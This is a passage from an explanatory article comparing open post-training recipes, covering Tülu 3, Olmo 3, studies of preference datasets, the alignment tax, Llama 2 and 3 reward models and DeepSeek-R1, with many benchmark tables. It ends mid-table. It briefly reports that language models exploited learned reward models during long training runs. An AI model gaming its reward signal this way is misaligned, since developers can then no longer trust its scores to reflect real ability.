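| AGIEval (admission tests) | 59.3 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 35.4 | 39.3 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 7.4 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 26.4 |
| IFEval-OOD (new constraints) | 24.3 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 34.5 |
| HREF (instructions of 11 kinds) | 32.7 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Average | 34.2 | 37.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

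Meta's assistant won six of the seven tests at both sizes. It was about 3 points ahead on average at 8B and about 4 at 70B. (The paper prints Llama's 8B average as 36.4, but the seven scores average 37.4.)

The largest reversal was in mathematics. The 70B Tülu 3 model scored 6.6 points higher than Meta's on MATH but 12.6 points lower on a new test, DeepMind Mathematics. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and Tülu 3 had learned to use it everywhere. On the new test, this interfered with the model's intermediate steps and caused errors in extracting the final answer. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent.

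These results may be too favorable to Meta. Five of the seven tests were already public, and Lambert and colleagues point out that Meta may have used them while developing Llama. The other two were new, and Llama scored higher on both. But one of them, HREF, uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the judge for most of its tasks, so in the 70B comparison the judge was also one of the two models being compared.

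AlpacaEval 2 has a similar problem, but in Tülu 3's favor. It compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had labeled most of Tülu 3's preference pairs. Tülu 3 won on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama won on HREF, so on both tests the assistant more closely related to the grading models scored higher. I would not rely much on either test alone to decide which assistant is better at chat.

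The gains from one training stage to the next were more reliable than the lead over Meta. Lambert and colleagues paired five of the new tests with five development tests of the same skills. Between SFT and the final model, the average on the new tests rose from 29.9 to 32.4 at 8B and from 41.0 to 44.4 at 70B. The average on the paired development tests rose by 3.9 and 2.6 points. The improvements from DPO and RLVR therefore carried over to unfamiliar tests, though Llama had started from a higher level on them.

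### How much of Tülu 3 came from closed models

The Tülu 3 recipe is public, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wrote a large part of its SFT data. The main contributions were:

| SFT data | Prompts | Answers written by |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 219,940 | GPT-4o |
| Python programs | 34,999 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Prompts with exact constraints | 29,980 | GPT-4o |
| WildChat conversations | 100,000 | GPT-4 |

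Together these make up 41% of the 939,344 SFT prompts. The true share is higher because GPT-4o also rewrote answers that weaker models had written in other parts of the data.

When the team removed the three machine-written datasets for mathematics, programming and following exact constraints, the 8B SFT model's average fell from 60.1 to 58.6. Most of the loss was on IFEval, where the score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. The 1.5-point drop in the average is about 70% as large as the final 2.1-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

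The match between Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant is therefore evidence about open recipes that can draw on closed models, and weaker evidence about what a team could have done in 2024 with only open-weight models and volunteers.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI next applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model family with a fully open base, and calls the resulting assistants competitive with open-weight models of comparable size. In late 2025, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

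No other developer has an official assistant built on the Olmo 3 base, so the natural comparison is with open-weight models of the same size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3. That comparison mixes the effects of the base model and the post-training, and Qwen 3's base was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo 3's scores after each post-training stage still show what post-training added, because the base model stays the same.

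The table gives a selection of scores for the 32B reasoning model. The last row is an unweighted average of all 17 published scores.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
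| IFBench (exact constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |
| Average of all 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

DPO added 2.0 points, and the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added 1.7. For Olmo 3.1, the team continued to 2,300 steps, which added another 2.9. The team stopped there because it had run out of compute, although the scores were still rising. But the extra training erased all of the model's AlpacaEval gains since SFT.

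Olmo 3.1 averaged about 1.5 points higher than Qwen 3 32B, but one test, IFBench, again accounts for the whole lead. Olmo 3.1 scored 30.8 points higher on IFBench, and without that test it averaged 76.8 to Qwen's 77.1. Olmo's reinforcement learning included about 30,000 prompts with constraints, some taken from a training set that IFBench's creators had made alongside the test. The constraints in the test were new to the model, so the gain is real, but Qwen's developers had not necessarily trained for this skill. A newer Qwen model of the same size, Qwen 3 VL 32B, averaged 78.1 and beat Olmo 3.1 on most of the tests.

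The smaller reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B, did less well against its rivals. It averaged 62.2 after SFT, 64.3 after DPO and 67.1 at the end of training, compared with 70.2 for the slightly larger Qwen 3 8B. It was furthest behind on logic puzzles, programming and tests of knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues think the knowledge gap exists mainly because Alibaba distilled its small models from its largest one.

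Post-training made a much bigger difference to the 32B model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. Across 20 tests, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct averaged 52.1 after SFT, 61.4 after DPO and 66.2 after reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2025 scores after the same three stages were 8.2, 23.3 and 57.9. Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning switched off averaged 59.4 on the same 20 tests, and Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct averaged 71.7. The gain from DPO was also broader than in Tülu 3. AlpacaEval accounted for about 15% of it, and mathematics and reasoning scores also rose substantially.

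### Does DPO still help when reinforcement learning follows?

Many open reasoning-model projects skip preference training because their developers think it mainly adjusts tone and helpfulness. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with the 7B model. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the SFT model and from the DPO model, and averaged the scores from ten tests.

| Starting point | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
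|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed, so the gains from the two stages were mostly additive. Each score comes from a single run, and noise could explain part of a two-point difference. But the team also tracked several tests during training, and the model trained without DPO never overtook the one trained with it, though it caught up on some tests that the reinforcement learning targeted directly.

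Apertus 1.5 8B, another fully open model, went through the stages in a different order. It had reinforcement learning before DPO and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use their internal representations. Apertus's developers, like the Olmo team, published a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can measure the effect of the different order.

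Ettinger and colleagues also effectively repeated the Zephyr team's experiment with top-rated answers. They paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 before preference tuning.

| Further training of the 7B model | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3 |
| SFT on the Qwen 3 32B answers | 64.5 |
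| DPO, with the 32B answers chosen and the 0.6B answers rejected | 72.9 |

The student lost almost six points by imitating Qwen 3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the Qwen answers were worse than the examples the student had learned from during SFT. But the same answers helped once the student also saw bad ones. This is the delta learning idea applied to long chains of reasoning, and it agrees with what happened to Zephyr two years earlier on a different base model.

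### Where Olmo 3's teaching came from

For the reasoning models, open-weight models did most of the work that OpenAI's models had done for Zephyr and Tülu 3. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the chains of reasoning for SFT, and two Qwen models wrote the preference pairs. GPT-4.1 still did some smaller jobs, such as writing test cases for programs.

This makes the comparison with Qwen harder to interpret, because Olmo 3 was catching up with a family of models used in its training. Distillation alone can't fully explain Olmo's results, since Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B. Most of that lead appeared during the longer round of reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the answers to mathematics problems and no model had to supply the solutions.

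The older open datasets contributed less to Olmo 3 than to the earlier models. UltraFeedback supplied 32,778 of the 200,000 prompts for the reasoning models' preference pairs, or about 16%, and OpenAssistant supplied 1,762. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the prompts from these datasets and generated new answers with the two Qwen models. They always marked the larger model's answer as the better one, so they did not need GPT-4's ratings.

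## Which abilities preference data raises

In Tülu 3, much of the gain from preference training was on a single chat benchmark. We can't tell from Tülu 3 alone whether that is typical, because its developers chose the data to suit their own goals. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran a broader test by training one model separately on each of the main public preference datasets and measuring what changed.

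### One model, fourteen training runs

Each of the 14 runs applied DPO to the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, which is built on Meta's Llama 2. The runs covered 13 datasets, because two runs used UltraFeedback, one for each of its two sets of GPT-4 scores.

The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories, which count equally in the overall average. MMLU is the only test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA is the only test of truthfulness. Reasoning combines GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and coding combines two sets of Python tasks. The safety tests check whether a model produces toxic text and whether it refuses the right requests. Instruction following combines IFEval with the two versions of AlpacaEval, both judged by a GPT-4 model.

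| Preference data | Source of the judgments | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | Models | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | Models | 55.6 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
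| Nectar | Models | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Orca Pairs | Models | 55.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Capybara | Models | 55.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
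| SHP-2 | Web votes | 55.4 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800K | People | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Models | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| 2023 Chatbot Arena votes | People | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
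| 2024 Chatbot Arena votes | People | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback's aspect scores raised the average the most, by 4.2 points. Truthfulness and instruction following account for about 85% of that gain. Knowledge scores barely changed in any run. HH-RLHF raised the average by 1.3 points, all of it from truthfulness, while the other five categories together fell slightly.

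A model can become much more truthful without learning new facts. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a model can improve by no longer repeating them. The leaked TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback don't explain the gain, because Ivison and colleagues removed them before training. Training on those 811 prompts alone lowered truthfulness by a point.

Three datasets lowered the average score. The two from Chatbot Arena lowered it the most, with nearly all of the loss in safety, although both raised instruction following by more than 6 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Volunteers who type a harmful request may also vote for the model that answers it over the one that refuses.

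The choice of prompts also affects which abilities improve. Ivison and colleagues trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, each with prompts from a single source, and every source gave the best result in at least one category. For example, ShareGPT prompts were best for instruction following and UltraChat prompts for reasoning. The strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of less than a point between datasets could be noise.

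Training on UltraFeedback with PPO instead of DPO raised the average score to 62.2, and a larger reward model added 0.6 points, mostly from GSM8K. Across five datasets, PPO did better than DPO in coding, safety and reasoning but worse in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being shown how, which may explain their advantage in reasoning.

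Ivison and colleagues also applied the same SFT data to a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. This lets readers compare the effect of preference data with that of a better base model. The table shows changes from the Tülu 2 13B SFT model.

| Category | UltraFeedback with DPO | UltraFeedback with PPO | Llama 3 8B base, SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −0.1 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Reasoning | +3.1 | +4.2 | +10.8 |
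| Coding | +0.8 | +2.6 | +11.3 |
| Truthfulness | +12.7 | +14.9 | +2.6 |
| Safety | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Instruction following | +8.6 | +10.2 | −1.6 |
| Average | +4.2 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

The averages are similar, but the gains are in mostly different abilities. The newer base model, though smaller, improved reasoning and coding, while UltraFeedback mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. UltraFeedback had a similar effect on the Llama 3 model, where PPO with the larger reward model raised truthfulness and instruction following by more than 13 points each and knowledge by half a point.

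### Newer preference data and mathematics

Preference data can raise mathematics scores more than this if it includes enough suitable prompts. In 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five open datasets on eight models, using the same training settings and 14 benchmarks. The table gives results for two of the datasets on two models already trained with SFT on the Tülu 3 data.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 pairs |
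|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 76.8 |
| MATH | 12.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.9 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| Average of 14 | 50.1 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

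Knowledge again hardly changed, but the Tülu 3 pairs raised Llama's MATH score by more than 10 points. Lambert and colleagues measured almost the same gain for their own 8B model, though they used a different test setup that gave much higher scores before and after DPO.

Here UltraFeedback added 1.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, less than in the 2024 experiment. One likely reason is that none of the 14 benchmarks uses a chat judge, so the average leaves out much of what UltraFeedback improves. The SFT models were also stronger than those in the 2024 experiment.

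Specialized preference data can improve one ability while weakening another. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC, a school science test, from 55.0 to 45.1. The same data did not lower Qwen's ARC score.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by preference training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's models of many sizes on the HH-RLHF judgments and tested them for this loss on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

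The effect of RLHF on benchmark scores depended on model size. Small models got much worse. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it contained a few. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only benchmark where the large models did not improve.

The large models' gain disappeared once the base model had examples of the kind of answer the test required, which suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to understand the request. The small models may have lost ability because of the data rather than their size. Anthropic collected the judgments on answers from its 52-billion-parameter models, so the data fitted those models best, as Bai and colleagues note.

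Later results show that preference training doesn't always lower small models' scores. Djuhera and colleagues found that the Tülu 3 preference pairs raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 33.3 to 37.6. But the code dataset, which was less suitable, lowered the average of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 from 34.0 to 32.6.

### Nemotron's chat score

Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is a good test of whether chat scores track other abilities. Nvidia made it by retraining Meta's assistant with reinforcement learning, using preference data built on HelpSteer2. The table compares the two models on the Tülu 3 tests.

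| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 66.1 | +32.7 |
| HumanEval | 93.6 | 94.1 | +0.5 |
| MATH | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 83.8 | −1.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.5 | 85.5 | −4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 62.6 | −4.2 |
| BigBench-Hard | 83.0 | 78.5 | −4.5 |
| Safety | 76.5 | 69.0 | −7.5 |
| IFEval | 88.0 | 79.9 | −8.1 |
| DROP | 77.0 | 68.8 | −8.2 |
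| GSM8K | 93.7 | 84.7 | −9.0 |
| PopQA | 46.4 | 36.4 | −10.0 |
| Average | 74.1 | 72.0 | −2.1 |

Nemotron's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, nearly doubled, while its average on the other 11 tests fell by 5.3 points. The overall average fell much less because it includes AlpacaEval 2.

Some of the loss probably comes from the formatting failures that Lambert and colleagues warn about, though they don't single out Nemotron. The two mathematics tests support this, since Nemotron lost 9 points on GSM8K but only 1.4 on MATH, which is much harder. The GSM8K grader takes the last number in the response as the answer, so it would mark a correct solution wrong if a closing remark contained another number. The MATH grader depends less on where the answer appears.

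The drop on IFEval is a real failure even if formatting caused it, since that test measures whether a model does exactly what the user asked. Nearly all of the safety loss came from one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to stop a model from refusing, on which the score fell from 80.0 to 36.3. Nemotron did slightly better than Llama on three of the other five safety tests.

Magpie 8B, a model trained on machine-generated conversations, is a more extreme case. Of the 8B-class models that Lambert and colleagues compared, it had the best AlpacaEval 2 score (49.0) but the worst overall average, and it scored 5.1 on MATH.

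The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions during a single training run. Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its chat score on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising. Its score on IFEval, which tests following exact instructions, peaked after half a pass, and its score on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, peaked after one. Both then fell. A team that watched only the chat score would have kept training despite these declines.

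### Correcting for length and style

A judge can favor long answers, headings, bullet points or a confident, friendly tone. Such a bias affects both training and evaluation. If the labelers or GPT-4 favored long answers, preference training makes the model write longer ones, and a similar judge then gives those answers higher scores in a chat test.

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length with a regression, which Dubois and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In simplified form, it estimates the chance that a model beats the baseline on prompt $x$ as

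$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + b\,\ell + c_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\ell$ measures how much longer its answer is, $b$ is the effect of that extra length on the judge, and $c_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The corrected score is the win rate the formula predicts when $\ell$ is zero.

Suppose a model with long answers wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.41. If length contributes 0.60 to the log-odds, removing it leaves −0.19, or a corrected win rate of about 45%. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is only partial evidence that the correction removes bias, because Arena's voters also have preferences about style. In 2024 Arena's operators added a similar correction for length, headings, bold text and lists.

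Developers can also address length bias in the preference data. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate verbosity separately from helpfulness. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset, so a reward model trained on the new ratings is less likely to learn to favor long answers. Their 70B reward model also subtracts 0.4 from an answer's score for each point of verbosity. The Tülu 3 team instead corrected for length during training, using length-normalized DPO.

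None of this removes style bias entirely. The AlpacaEval 2 scores for Nemotron and Magpie are already corrected for length, so their lead must come from something other than length, such as tone, layout or answers that really are better for ordinary chat.

### Does post-training only draw out existing abilities?

These results fit an older argument that post-training only draws out the knowledge and abilities a model gained in pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for it. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches them which style and format to use.

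Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT. But the models had copied ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, and on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily, they closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. The researchers argued that open developers should therefore work on better base models. Their finding also weakens LIMA's evidence, since human ratings of chat answers had made the imitation models look better than they were.

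One reply is that these experiments used too little data, or data that was too general. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used more than 900,000 SFT examples, many aimed at particular skills. When they left out the mathematics data, the 8B SFT model's score fell from 31.5 to 23.5 on MATH and from 32.3 to 23.3 on DeepMind Mathematics, which they had not used during development. The mathematics data therefore improved performance beyond the test used in development, which a thousand examples of good style would probably not have done.

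A higher score can come from abilities the model already had. Ivison and colleagues' SFT model solved 46% of GSM8K problems with one answer each. When it wrote 16 answers to each problem and a 70B reward model picked one, it solved 67%. PPO training with the same reward model raised the score to only 58%, or 62% when the training prompts came from GSM8K's own training set. The SFT model could already produce correct solutions to many of the problems it usually failed, and PPO made some of those solutions more likely.

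That is still a large practical gain. A user normally wants one answer, and generating 16 for every question takes 16 times as much compute, plus the compute to run the reward model.

### The pass@k test

Researchers now test the drawing-out argument by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

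$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@100 is 99.4%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model is much more reliable on the first problem, but pass@100 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

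In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models trained with RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

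Some of the base models' success may come from lucky guesses, because a mathematics test usually checks only the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the reasoning as well. Under that stricter rule, the trained models stayed ahead at large $k$.

Longer training may also change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks, beat its base model across many values of $k$. It also solved some tasks that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. The gains depended on how good the base model already was at a task.

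Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task to avoid the question of what a model might have seen in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model learned to combine operations in ways that were not in its training, including in longer chains. SFT on the same data did not have this effect. This shows that reinforcement learning can add a skill by combining existing ones, although the task was much simpler than real mathematics.

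Pass@k can understate what a base model is able to do. In an older study, Bai and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter code model on HumanEval before and after RLHF with preference data that contained almost no code. The RLHF version did better at every $k$ up to 100, but the base model did slightly better than the RLHF version once its prompt included a couple of code examples. The base model already had the ability that RLHF seemed to add, but 100 attempts with a plain prompt had not been enough to reveal it.

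Most of the evidence suggests that short rounds of preference training or RLVR mainly make a model more reliable at things it can already do, while long reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what it can do. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, can give it solutions that its base model does not reach even with many attempts. An open dataset containing such reasoning can therefore transfer ability from the stronger model, which preference labels are much less likely to do.

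## What the developers of the leading open-weight models used

The lag depends on the best open-weight model at the time, so a dataset that improves hundreds of smaller models doesn't directly change it. Meta and DeepSeek made six of the ten leaders on Epoch's index listed earlier, and both companies have described their post-training in some detail. Meta used open preference data for Llama 2 in 2023, but said it collected its preference data for Llama 3 internally. DeepSeek has relied mainly on checkable problems and on its own models' judgments.

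### Llama 2's reward models

Meta's Llama 2 is the clearest case of a leading developer training on open preference data. *Llama 2* (2023) lists the comparisons Meta gathered from open datasets alongside those its own annotators made.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 166,353 | 225 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 371 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 237 |
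| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 440 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 338 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 123 |
| All open data | 1,502,812 | 394 |
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 | 799 |

(The total that Meta prints is 1,577 lower than the sum of its rows.)

The open comparisons slightly outnumber Meta's, but 69% of them come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and only 11% come from HH-RLHF. Meta's examples are also about twice as long, so the open datasets make up roughly a third of the combined text.

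Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different mixes of this data. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount drawn from its safety comparisons and the open datasets. Meta's wording leaves the exact split unclear, but the open datasets probably supplied between a quarter and a half of the total. It trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, plus 10% helpfulness data. During PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward when that score was below 0.15 or the prompt might draw an unsafe answer, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who made the HH-RLHF comparisons, therefore had some influence on what Llama 2 Chat refuses.

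Meta says it first used the open datasets to start training its reward models while its annotators were still collecting comparisons. It kept them afterwards because it saw no harm from them, and because they could help the reward models generalize and make them harder to exploit. It gives no figure for that benefit. Meta also trained a separate reward model on open data to check whether Llama 2 Chat was exploiting the main ones, and found no sign of it.

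Outside reward models were poor substitutes for Meta's own. Meta tested several on pairs of responses its annotators had judged, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAssistant's reward model agreed with the annotators 53.8% of the time, GPT-4 58.6% and Meta's helpfulness model 63.2%. The gap between OpenAssistant's model and Meta's was smaller on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, where they scored 67.7% and 72.0%. OpenAssistant's model was much smaller than Meta's, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

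Meta's comparisons contained information that a plain preference pair lacks. Annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale of four levels, and Meta added a margin $m$ to the usual reward-model loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)-m\right)$$

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models with a margin in the loss, which was larger for pairs with a clear winner. If the chosen answer's score is one point higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of one, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it added little once there was more data.

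Like Anthropic with HH-RLHF, Meta collected new comparisons every week on answers from recent versions of its assistant, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the model it scores has changed. Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting it. Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta* says the Llama 2 paper publicly confirmed what people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying privately, that the reward model is the key to RLHF.

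Few open teams could have paid for such a process. If each judgment took five minutes and labor cost $20 an hour, as assumed earlier for HelpSteer2, judging 1.4 million comparisons once would cost about $2.4 million, not counting quality control.

Meta kept open comparisons in its training mixture but largely dropped open SFT data. It set aside millions of SFT examples from other people's datasets, used 27,540 from its own annotators instead, and reports that the results notably improved. The open comparisons probably saved Meta time at the start. With 1.4 million comparisons of its own, Meta would likely have reached similar reward models without them, but only a training run without the open data could confirm that.

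### Llama 3: private data, public methods

Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that came closest to closing the gap with closed models, nearly matched the best of them in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its human preference data as internally collected. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English conversation, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages. Meta doesn't give the number of comparisons, only a combined figure of 10 million samples for SFT and preference modeling. The open dataset UltraFeedback therefore has no visible role in the model.

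Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each one, annotators compared answers from two different models and could then edit the better answer. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The current chat model then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one for the next round of SFT. Finally, Meta ran DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons, and left out pairs in which the chosen answer was only slightly better.

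DPO came from researchers at Stanford. Meta had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. Meta added a second loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable. Without such a term, DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely.

Meta also borrowed from open software for the sampling stage. It adopted PagedAttention, the memory method behind vLLM, and shared the stored results for a prompt among all the answers to it. Together these changes more than doubled the speed of sampling. Llama 3's training method also came from public research, though its preference data was private.

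Meta was already using programs to check answers, though not yet to provide a reward. Training Llama 3 405B on code it had written didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then had Llama 3 solve about a million programming tasks, ran the solutions through syntax checks and tests, and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Only solutions that passed every check went into the SFT data.

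### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable problems

DeepSeek made such checks the main source of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, had no SFT or preference training. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the V3 base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. It received rewards for answers that passed a program's check and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

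R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Those steps covered the training set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 distinct problems, compared with about 30,000 for Tülu 3.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning training because it had seen language models exploit them in long runs. It concludes that reasoning depends more on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute than on large-scale human annotation. Of these three, an open preference dataset can supply only hard questions, from some of its prompts.

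R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. R1 therefore went through four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. A second round of SFT, on selected reasoning answers and on other material such as writing.
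4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. General prompts and preference-based rewards entered only in the last 400.

The table shows scores after each stage. R1-Zero is a separate model and not an earlier version of R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
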